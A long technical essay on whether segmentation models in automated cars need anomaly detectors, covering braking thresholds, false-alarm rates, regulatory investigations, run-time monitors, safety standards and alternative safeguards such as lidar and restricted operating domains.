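If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At exactly that probability, the car would brake for nothing 1,000 times for every real hazard, and the total harm from those false brakings would equal the harm from one miss.

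The harm from a collision and the harm from unnecessary braking change from moment to moment. If a lorry close behind makes unnecessary braking ten times as harmful, the threshold for braking rises to about 1%. In a car park, where a collision might be only 50 times as harmful as unnecessary braking, the threshold is about 2%.

The danger of a rear-end collision depends on how much speed the car loses. If the following driver copies the braking t seconds later, the gap shrinks by t times the loss of speed. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking to a stop shortens the gap by 37.5 m, which is more than many drivers leave. Braking briefly for a false alarm and losing 7 m/s shortens it by only 10.5 m. Braking for a real hazard carries the same danger, which the simple rule omits.

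Higher speed makes a collision worse, which lowers the threshold, but it also leaves less time to collect evidence. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and 82 m from 110 km/h. Suppose the detector first flags a box 40 cm wide and high at 80 m, where it covers only about 80 pixels in the camera described above. At 50 km/h, the car can observe the box for another four seconds before it has to brake, but at 110 km/h it is already too close to stop.

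The car can also slow gently instead of braking hard or doing nothing. Suppose hard braking causes 1 unit of harm when it is unnecessary and prevents 1,000 units when the hazard is real, while gentle slowing causes 0.01 and prevents 500. Gentle slowing is then better than driving on once p exceeds about 0.002%, and hard braking is better than gentle slowing once p exceeds about 0.2%. Between those values, the car should slow gently and keep looking. Weak flags are therefore useful, because the car can respond to them without braking hard.

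All of these rules need a probability, and an anomaly score is not one. The score doesn't account for how rare hazards are, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such regions are hazards. Suppose one frame in a million shows a hazard in the car's path, and the detector flags 95% of those frames and 0.1% of the others. For every hazard frame it flags, it also flags about 1,050 harmless ones, so p is about 0.095%, just below the threshold. If a second frame gave independent evidence of the same quality, p would rise to about 47%.

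Developers can calibrate the scores by counting how often flags with a given score turn out to be hazards. But near a threshold of 0.1% hazard probability, 10,000 reviewed flags would include only about ten hazards, too few for a precise estimate. The calibration might also stop holding when conditions change, such as after the first snowfall.

### False alarms per kilometre

A car that drives at 50 km/h and processes ten frames a second processes 720 frames per kilometre. If the detector raises a false alarm in 0.1% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 1.4 km.

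A common remedy is to act only on a region that the detector flags in several consecutive frames. However, a crack in the road that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the errors are not independent. If they were, requiring three frames would reduce false alarms to fewer than one per million kilometres. If instead a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into each following frame, and 0.1% of all frames still contain one, false alarms come in runs that average five frames.

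| Consecutive frames required | Distance between false alarms, independent errors | Distance between false alarms, persistent errors | Minimum added delay | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 km | 7 km | none | none |
| 2 | about 1,400 km | 9 km | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 | over 1 million km | 11 km | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 5 | – | 17 km | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| 10 | – | 52 km | 0.9 s | 12.5 m |

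When errors persist across frames, waiting for ten frames before braking makes false alarms only about seven times rarer. A fleet that drives two million kilometres a day would still brake unnecessarily nearly 39,000 times a day.

The delay can also be much longer than the minimum, because one missed frame restarts the count. If the detector catches an object in 95% of frames, independently, it takes an average of 5.8 frames to catch it five times in a row. If it catches a small, distant object in only half of them, it takes an average of 62 frames, or about six seconds. Developers can shorten the delay by accepting, for example, four detections out of six, or by adding up evidence along the object's track. Uber's one-second suppression of emergency braking also accepted a delay to reduce false alarms, but much more crudely.

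The assumed error rate is generous, since the entropy-trained network raised one false alarm for about every two test images. On LostAndFound, the newer detector by Ilyas and colleagues found 1,245 of 1,928 objects and raised 2,565 false alarms, so two out of three alarms were false even in a dataset made for obstacles. Better thresholds, tracking and a check of the car's path would remove many of them, but these results don't show how many would remain per kilometre.

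### Unwanted braking in ordinary cars

Ordinary cars with driver assistance sometimes brake when nothing is in the way, and US investigators have collected thousands of reports of this. The reports help show the consequences of a false alarm, although these systems are not detectors of unseen classes.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla received 25,731 reports. Typically, a car on a fast road with nothing ahead of it slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions, and found that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause one.

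That is consistent with a simple calculation. If a car suddenly loses 20 mph and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 13 m. Tesla released software updates in 2022, and complaints fell to 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026 without requiring action, but noted that it had not ruled out a safety defect.

Honda's emergency braking system has a worse record. NHTSA counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to unwanted braking in Honda CR-V and Accord vehicles. Around 3 million vehicles are under investigation, with 2,876 complaints (Carrier Management, 2024). Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits, but many customers reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. In January 2025, NHTSA began a similar engineering analysis of about 295,000 other Hondas (*Inadvertent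 Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025).

The 2,876 Honda complaints include 47 crashes, or about one in 61. If one false braking in 61 led to a crash, and every missed hazard led to an equally bad one, the braking threshold would be about 1.6%, not 0.1%. The true crash rate is surely much lower, since a driver who crashes is far more likely to complain than one who is only startled. The more than 25,000 Tesla reports include no crashes, which also suggests that a brief, moderate loss of speed is much safer than a hard stop. Neither investigation gives the number of false brakings per kilometre.

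### Monitors and fallback plans

A detector of unseen classes is a kind of run-time monitor, a component that watches another component during operation and raises an alarm when that component's output looks unreliable. The alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do, called a fallback. For an automated car, the fallback usually ends in a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. Stopping on the hard shoulder probably achieves this, but stopping in the fast lane may create a new hazard, a problem that also complicated the choice in the flooded-lane recall.

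*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a way to keep a fallback available at all times. MPC, or model predictive control, repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement ahead. The controller accepts a plan only if the vehicle could switch from it to a second plan that ends in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without knowing its exact state. In simulations, the monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the vehicle would have been safe without it. The system also had no way to return to normal operation, so a single false alarm would end the trip in a taxi with this design.

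A fallback that the developer chose in advance may not suit the hazard. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) uses a model that interprets images and text to propose places the vehicle could retreat to, and plans a route that avoids areas the model labels unsafe. The baseline methods in its comparison simply stay 2 metres away from physical objects, which would be enough for a parked car but too little for a burning one. However, the method relies on another large model to interpret a scene that the first model has already failed to interpret reliably.

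A drone that loses its navigation cannot simply stop. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, propose that the drone use semantic segmentation to find a landing site away from busy roads, and a run-time monitor to check the choice. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) reports that the later steps made no errors when given correct label maps, so the monitor mainly checks the segmentation. One version of the monitor segments the area around each proposed site again at full resolution and rejects the site if it finds anything forbidden.

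*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) tested that version on 420 aerial images, most of them altered with fog, blur or other disturbances. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how well it rejected bad sites, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would land. When the monitor wrongly rejected every good site, the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was, so false alarms could make the outcome more dangerous.

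Monitors already in use can also fail to raise an alarm. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a function in Tesla's driver-assistance software meant to recognise when poor visibility has degraded the system. The alleged problem, in an estimated 2.4 million cars, is that the function failed to recognise this and warn the driver appropriately. Poor visibility is a well-known domain shift and should be easier to prepare for than an object nobody has thought of.

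### What standards and regulations require

Safety engineers distinguish a part that breaks from a design that is inadequate even when every part works. A model that runs as designed but labels a sofa "road" has an inadequate design. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards in road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Under ISO 21448, engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A sofa in the lane is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone thinks of it or a car meets one. Once it is known, the developer can change the design and test the result. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is also acceptable. A detector can trigger a response in the car and, in the data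 centre, find scenarios that the developer had not listed. The standard does not require developers to use a detector.

Two related documents also leave the choice open. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, treats run-time monitoring as one of several possible measures. Under UL 4600, a US standard (third edition, 2023), the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument has to address things the developer did not foresee, but it can rely on any suitable technology.

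Binding rules also focus on the outcome. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to detect the risk of a collision with other road users or a suddenly appearing obstacle, and mentions debris and lost loads. This is the closest to a rule about unknown objects, but the car can comply without identifying an obstacle as unfamiliar. UN Regulation 157 (2021), on automated lane keeping, requires a manoeuvre that minimises risk if the driver does not take over when asked. The draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relied on safety cases and audits.

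The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving and has regulated it mainly through recalls and crash reporting. FMVSS 127, NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking in ordinary cars, covers braking for vehicles and pedestrians. It also includes tests for false braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. None of these texts, as issued, requires anomaly segmentation. Regulators amend them often, so a developer seeking approval has to check the version in force.

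### Tests of whole driving systems

The safety claim most needs tests in which a car drives the same routes with and without a detector of unseen classes, so that researchers can compare collisions and unnecessary stops. These tests must be closed-loop, meaning the car's actions affect what its sensors record next. Closed-loop tests of run-time monitors are rare, and those closest to this design measure something slightly different.

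Guerin and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to run 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They disturbed the camera images with smoke, glare, rain and simulated faults. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the simulations, or about eight. The monitor prevented half of those collisions, but it cut the share of time the car spent driving by 80 percentage points.

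The same monitor had looked good when judged frame by frame. It caught about three quarters of the frames in which the pedestrian detector made an error, and false alarms occurred in only 6.5% of all frames. But each simulation lasted up to 220 frames, and the first alarm stopped the car for good. Guerin and colleagues also assumed that the car could stop instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would be on a road. The monitor did not check for unseen classes, so the result mainly shows that a low error rate per frame is a poor guide to how well a car will drive.

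In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a monitor estimates whether the car's planned path will lead to a collision, and its alarms trigger braking in a simulator. This estimate is closer to what a car needs than an unfamiliarity score. But 50.4% of the test samples were labelled as risky, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on ordinary roads, where almost no moments are risky.

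*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests the effect of choosing where in the image an object detector should look. It uses 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, on which the car has to brake for vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, all of them familiar classes. The proposed method had 2 preventable collisions in 465 drives, and the four alternatives had between 5 and 8. Even the largest difference could be due to chance, because two equally good methods with 10 collisions between them would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 8 about one time in nine. The paper limits its conclusions to braking behaviour and does not claim to measure driving safety.

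Other studies put unfamiliar objects on the road but do not add a detector. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal crossing the road or a completely blocked street. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes.

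Unfamiliar obstacles in the lane were among the hardest cases. The four best models scored between 11 and 23 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines driving quality and success. TransFuser++, which uses both a camera and lidar, failed to recognise obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. In another scene, it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

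PlanT 2.0 shows most clearly that flagging an obstacle is not enough to produce a safe action. The model receives exact object positions from the simulator, so it needs no detector, yet it scored only 11.7 on the unfamiliar obstacles and swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. A planner with hand-written rules, given the same kind of information, scored 94.6 over all the changed routes, compared with 96.3 on the originals. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so they were not unknown to it, but its score still shows that the routes were solvable. The learned planner failed because it did not use the positions properly.

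*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports the same weakness with a familiar object. When a stationary vehicle was added to 24 reconstructed road scenes, the share of drives that ended in a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, even though the driving model could replan as it approached the vehicle. A developer who connected an unseen-class detector to a planner like this would have little reason to expect fewer crashes.

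Fail2Drive's paired routes would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could drive each route with the detector on and with it off, using a planner known to respond to flags. Road tests would take much longer. If a fleet hit a dangerous unfamiliar object once every 10 million kilometres, a detector that prevented half of these collisions would reduce the expected number over 100 million kilometres from ten to five, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

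## Whether other safeguards can replace anomaly detection

A car can stop for a sofa by detecting something solid in its lane and braking, without any software recognising that the sofa is unfamiliar. Developers could also let the segmentation model use any word as a class, replace the label map with a model that plans a path directly from camera images, limit where and how fast the car drives, or have a person watch it. If any of these works as well as an anomaly detector, the last premise of the argument for detectors is false.

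### Detecting objects without naming them

Lidar measures the position of each point its laser pulses hit by timing their reflections. A simple obstacle finder fits a surface to the ground, removes the points that lie on it and groups the rest into objects. An armchair in the lane stands well above the road, so this method should detect it whatever its class. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, although the software never labelled her correctly.

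Low and small objects are harder. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, warn that methods which remove the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Part of the reason is the spacing of the beams. Suppose a lidar sits 1.8 m above the road and its beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions. At 50 m, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart, so a box 40 cm wide and high reflects about five of them. On the road surface, the gap between one row of points and the next is roughly

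gap = d² · θ / h

where d is the distance, θ the angle between beams in radians and h the height of the lidar. At 50 m the gap is 4.8 m, so a ladder lying flat across the lane would usually fall between two rows. At 20 m the gap is down to 0.8 m, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop.

A stereo camera measures distance from how far an object shifts between two side-by-side images. The top of an object hides a piece of road farther away, so it shifts more than that road would. The difference in pixels is f · B · H / (d · h), where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two cameras, H the height of the object, d its distance from the cameras and h the height of the cameras. With f = 1,774, B = 0.3 m and h = 1.4 m, a 40 cm box at 50 m differs from the road by about 3 pixels, which software can measure easily. A plank 5 cm thick at the same distance differs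 by about 0.4 pixels, which is close to the measurement error.

Some hazards are difficult for other reasons:

| In the lane | What lidar and radar usually register | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Armchair | many lidar points well above the road | the car stops |
| Plank lying flat | few lidar points above the road, weak radar echo | the car may drive over it |
| Plastic bag | lidar points much like those of a solid object, little radar echo | the car may brake for nothing |
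| Dense smoke | lidar points from the smoke itself, little radar echo | depends on how the software filters the points |
| Flood water | a level surface, or no lidar points at all | the car may drive in |

A plastic bag and a rock of the same size fill the same space, so a car that relies on shape alone has to brake for both. Radar mostly passes through the bag, but it also reflects only weakly off a block of foam or dry wood. The software has to recognise the bag to treat it differently.

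Developers filter out lidar points from rain, dust and exhaust fumes so that the car does not stop for them, and the same filter could remove a column of smoke. Radar can at least detect a fire engine behind the smoke.

Still water reflects a slanting laser beam away from the sensor, and any points it does return form a flat surface like a road. A detailed elevation map could help, because if it shows a 60 cm dip and the sensors find a level surface across it, the difference is the depth of the water. But the developer would have to think of that check in advance.

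A system with a single camera can also look for anything that interrupts the road surface, whatever its class. The obstacle task from Chan and colleagues measures this, but it counts only pixels within the road area that annotators marked. A car has to find that area itself, usually with a segmentation model.

### Results on lidar benchmarks

A network that assigns classes to lidar points also has the closed-set problem. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar segmentation model that labels an armchair on the road as "road". The points still outline the chair, but a planner that uses only the labels would treat the space it occupies as free.

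STU, the main benchmark for this problem, has 70 sequences with anomalies, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. In 68 of them, the researchers placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads. The other two show objects they came across in ordinary traffic. A typical scan contains about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an anomaly. The scores include only objects within 50 m that have at least five lidar points, which leaves out the hardest cases.

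In the table below, "objects found" is the share of objects that the detector outlined with at least 50% overlap. The researchers keep the test set's labels private. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), who also developed RGDB, report the COVAL figures in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*.

| Detector | Set | AP | FPR95 | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
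| Three-network ensemble (2025) | test | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| NDP (2026) | test | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% |
| Three-network ensemble (2025) | validation | 6.9% | 37.3% | 17.7% |
| NDP (2026) | validation | 74.2% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| COVAL (2026) | validation | 89.0% | 0.13% | 67.9% |
| RGDB (2026) | validation | 90.0% | 0.08% | 65.7% |

AP on the test set rose more than tenfold in about a year, but NDP still outlined only about one object in four there. NDP found about twice that share on the validation set, so the COVAL and RGDB results may also fall on new scenes. A car could still brake for an object that counts as not found because the detector outlined it badly. RGDB also marked 331 false objects in 1,960 scans, or about 1.7 a second at ten scans a second, although many would be repeats of the same error.

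Much of the improvement came from better stand-ins for unseen objects. Li and colleagues raise some points on a patch of road in a normal scan by a smooth random amount, and the network learns to flag the resulting irregular bump. When they trained only on the unlabelled objects already in the data, such as bins and lamps, validation AP was 2.1%. It was 67.1% with bumps alone and 74.2% with bumps plus a softer use of the unlabelled objects. A network trained on bumps may well do worse on an open manhole or a steel sheet, which do not rise above the road.

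These scores are weak evidence of whether plain geometry can replace an anomaly detector. A system that marked every solid thing would do badly on STU, because parked cars and walls would count as false alarms, but a car that stopped for anything solid in its path might be quite safe. The best methods in the table themselves detect unseen classes, using lidar instead of camera images.

Adding cameras has so far helped less than one might expect. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined eight camera views with an existing lidar detector and raised its AP on the validation set from 27.5% to 35.7%. Adapting the lidar part to STU had already brought it to 30.0%. With the images replaced by fixed values learned in training, AP was still 33.5%, so images of the actual scene added only about two points. NDP, which uses no camera, scores more than twice as high.

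### Predicting occupied space

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is occupied. Semantic versions also give each occupied voxel a class. In principle, a planner could ignore the classes and avoid every occupied voxel, so a sofa would be no harder to handle than another car.

Adding class labels to occupancy prediction does not by itself solve the problem of unfamiliar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) describes how standard networks force these objects into known categories. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) show a network mistaking a piece of clothing for a bicyclist and find that such networks often assign anomalies to rare known classes with too much confidence. A planner that avoids all occupied space would still avoid the clothing. The dangerous error is labeling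 an object "empty", which in these networks is one more label that competes with the known classes.

Many of these networks use only cameras, so they infer occupied space from images instead of measuring it. They learned to do this from training scenes and could get it wrong for an object those scenes did not contain. Large voxels can also hide thin objects. If voxels are 20 cm high, a plank 5 cm thick can share a voxel with the road beneath it, and the output would look the same with or without the plank.

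### Using any word as a class

An open-vocabulary model uses a text encoder to turn each class name into a vector, and it turns each pixel or region into a vector of the same length. It then gives each pixel or region the name with the most similar vector. The developer can add "sofa" by typing the word, which removes most of the work of changing the class list. For objects that someone can anticipate, this is an alternative to collecting and labelling pictures.

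A longer list of words also causes errors. Suppose the model wrongly picks each added word for one image region in a million. With 10,000 words and 50 regions per image, that gives about one false label in every two images. Some of these would be harmless, such as "hatchback" for a car, but others would mark objects in the lane that aren't there. With a short list, the model picks the closest word even when none fits, as an ordinary model does.

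Someone still has to supply a word for each object, including those nobody anticipated. A strip of rubber torn from a lorry tyre might match "rope", "snake" or "asphalt" better than anything a developer had included. The general descriptions that Yan and Elger add to their detector may not help either, because whether an object is unusual depends on where it is as well as how it looks.

A language model could instead describe each image and suggest the words, provided that its description includes the strip of rubber. The segmentation model could also leave a region unlabelled when no word fits well. An unlabelled patch in the lane would be a useful warning, but the model would then be acting as an anomaly detector.

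Accuracy figures for road anomalies mostly come from detectors that use text as one ingredient. He and colleagues point out that open-vocabulary methods use text to recognise more categories, whereas their own detector uses descriptions of known classes to suppress false alarms. Their comparison with Mask2Anomaly, which uses no text, suggests where language helps:

| Test set | With text, AP / FPR95 | Mask2Anomaly, AP / FPR95 |
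|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 95.1 / 3.5 | 88.7 / 14.6 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 91.0 / 0.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
| RoadAnomaly (60 images) | 79.2 / 12.9 | 79.7 / 13.2 |

The text-based detector did better on RoadAnomaly21, where most objects are large and easy to name, and slightly worse on the small obstacles of RoadObstacle21. OoDDINO's text-driven object detector also did much worse on small objects than on large ones. Both results suggest that a large vocabulary does not help much with an object that covers only a few pixels, though neither measures open-vocabulary segmentation on its own.

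### Driving models without a class list

Some driving models, often called end-to-end models, produce a path from camera images without first making a label map. Developers train them largely on recordings of human drivers. Such a model does not have to assign a sofa to one of its training classes, such as road. If drivers in the recordings steered around many different objects, the model might learn to avoid whatever blocks the lane.

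Training data rarely shows drivers steering around unusual objects. Suppose one frame in a million shows a driver steering 3 m around one. Ignoring all these objects would add only three millionths of a metre to a model's average path error, so training would do almost nothing to correct the mistake. As with segmentation, objects absent from the data do not contribute to the training loss.

A model that predicts a single path can fail even with plentiful training examples. If half the drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 m to the left and half pass it 1.5 m to the right, the path with the lowest squared error goes straight into it. Developers can avoid this by training the model to output several paths with probabilities. A wide spread of paths may then mean that there are two good ways around the obstacle, or that the training data did not prepare the model for the scene. High entropy in a label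 map is hard to interpret because of the same ambiguity.

The problem still appears in recent tests. The driving models in the Fail2Drive simulations succeeded less often when the route contained something new, and *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* reports frequent collisions even with a stationary vehicle. These tests used simulated or reconstructed scenes, and a model trained on far more driving might do better.

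Errors in a path are also harder to find than errors in a label map. An engineer can see in a label map that a dog has the label "road", but must compare a path with the image to see that it passes through the dog. Developers can train the model to also produce a label map, but the path need not depend on it. Researchers have therefore begun to monitor the path itself for danger instead of detecting unfamiliar objects, as in the 2025 work on collision risk described earlier.

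Some newer driving models also generate a short explanation before they plan a path, such as "a mattress is blocking the lane". This could help, since a language model can describe many things that no driving dataset lists, but the explanation works as a safeguard only if it affects the path. A developer could test this by deleting the mattress from the text but not the image and checking whether the planned path changes. If the path stays the same, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the car will stop.

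### Limiting where and how fast the car drives

The operational design domain (ODD) sets the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated driving system may operate. Limiting speed is probably the most effective of these restrictions. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h stops in about 3.3 m, compared with 82 m for a car at 110 km/h. At that short range, the lidar described above places rows of points about 2 cm apart on the road, which makes even the ladder easy to detect. A false alarm is also less harmful, because a sudden stop from 15 km/h is unlikely to hurt anyone.

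Restricting where an automated vehicle operates can reduce the number of unfamiliar objects it encounters. On a fenced industrial site, the operator can control which other vehicles enter and have staff clear the roads. Not driving in snow or fog removes a good deal of domain shift, so an anomaly detector raises fewer false alarms.

None of these limits directly controls which objects a car encounters. An operator can exclude a road or a type of weather, but cannot prevent a mattress from falling off a van on a permitted road. Waymo responded to its flooding recall by keeping cars away from places and weather where they might meet deep water. A restriction based on forecasts would not protect a car from a burst water main on a dry day. The car would then have to detect that it had left its operating domain, which may be as difficult as detecting the hazard.

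Restrictions also make the vehicle less useful. Yan and Elger note that developers are already moving automated vehicles beyond constrained domains to whole cities and routes between cities. Each extension brings back some of the objects that the earlier limits kept out.

### Having a person watch

A person in the driver's seat isn't limited to a fixed list of classes and can usually judge at a glance whether a strange object is soft, heavy or alive. This helps only if the person is watching the road. The operator in Tempe was not, and it is hard to stay attentive during long stretches of uneventful driving.

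Even attentive people make mistakes. In the United States, road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and about 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation figures that Nekrasov and colleagues cite. Nearly all of the vehicles involved had human drivers. The figures do not distinguish crashes in which drivers failed to recognise the object from those in which they saw it too late or swerved into something else.

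Remote supervision has less time to work. If one employee watches 20 cars in turn for 3 seconds each, and an obstacle is visible for 4 seconds before the approaching car has to brake, the employee will look at that car during those 4 seconds only about 12% of the time, even before allowing for reaction time or a slow connection. The car could improve those odds by calling for help, but something on board would first have to detect that it needs help. Remote employees are more useful once the car has stopped, as when one guided the Zoox taxi back out of the smoke.

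Outside driving, human review can fully substitute for anomaly detection. If a doctor checks every organ outline a model draws on a scan before treatment, the doctor can correct an implant labelled as bone without any alert from the model. Reviewers may come to trust the outlines too much, but they have minutes to examine an image that doesn't change.

### Whether safeguards fail together

A developer would normally combine several of these measures, which can work much better than any one alone. If two safeguards each missed one object in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred.

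That calculation can be too optimistic, as two detectors tested by Jiang and colleagues show. One relies on known classes, and the other checks whether each part of a scan can be reconstructed from normal patterns. If an object is counted once for each scan in which it appears, the class-based detector completely missed 678 objects and the reconstruction detector 497. Both missed the same 429. The validation set contains roughly 2,300 such appearances large enough to score, so independent errors would have produced at most about 150 shared misses.

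Both detectors use the same lidar and the same underlying network, so some shared failures are unsurprising. A camera and a radar should share fewer. But a small, dark, flat object at night is hard for cameras, lidar, radar and people to detect, so adding safeguards helps least with such objects.

### Three versions of the claim

**Not every segmentation model needs its own anomaly detector.** A slow shuttle that stops for anything solid in its path can use a segmentation model safely without one, and so can a hospital where a doctor checks each result. Geometric sensing, a restricted domain, human supervision and a road obstacle detector that ignores class all support this conclusion. Open-vocabulary segmentation supports it only weakly, because the model still has to choose among the words it has. End-to-end driving does not support it, because it removes the segmentation model instead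 of making one safe.

**Every deployed system needs some means of handling unseen classes.** This claim is much weaker than the claim that developers need anomaly segmentation, because other safeguards, such as lidar and a cautious planner, would also satisfy it. It does not hold where the developer controls every object the camera can see, as on an enclosed production line, or where a wrong label does little harm. Neither exception covers cars on public roads, so the claim is hard to dispute for driving.

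Whether a car can be deployed safely with neither an anomaly detector nor another safeguard against unfamiliar objects depends on how often it meets dangerous ones and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose such a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object in its path every 10 million kilometres, hits half of them, and one in 50 of those collisions kills someone. That is one death per billion kilometres, which a regulator might accept. If the car meets one every 100,000 kilometres instead, the rate is one death per 10 million kilometres. The claim that safe deployment is impossible without any safeguard is weakest in a restricted domain, which can reduce both the number of encounters and the speed of impact. The claim is more plausible on fast public roads, but the encounter rate would have to come from fleet records.
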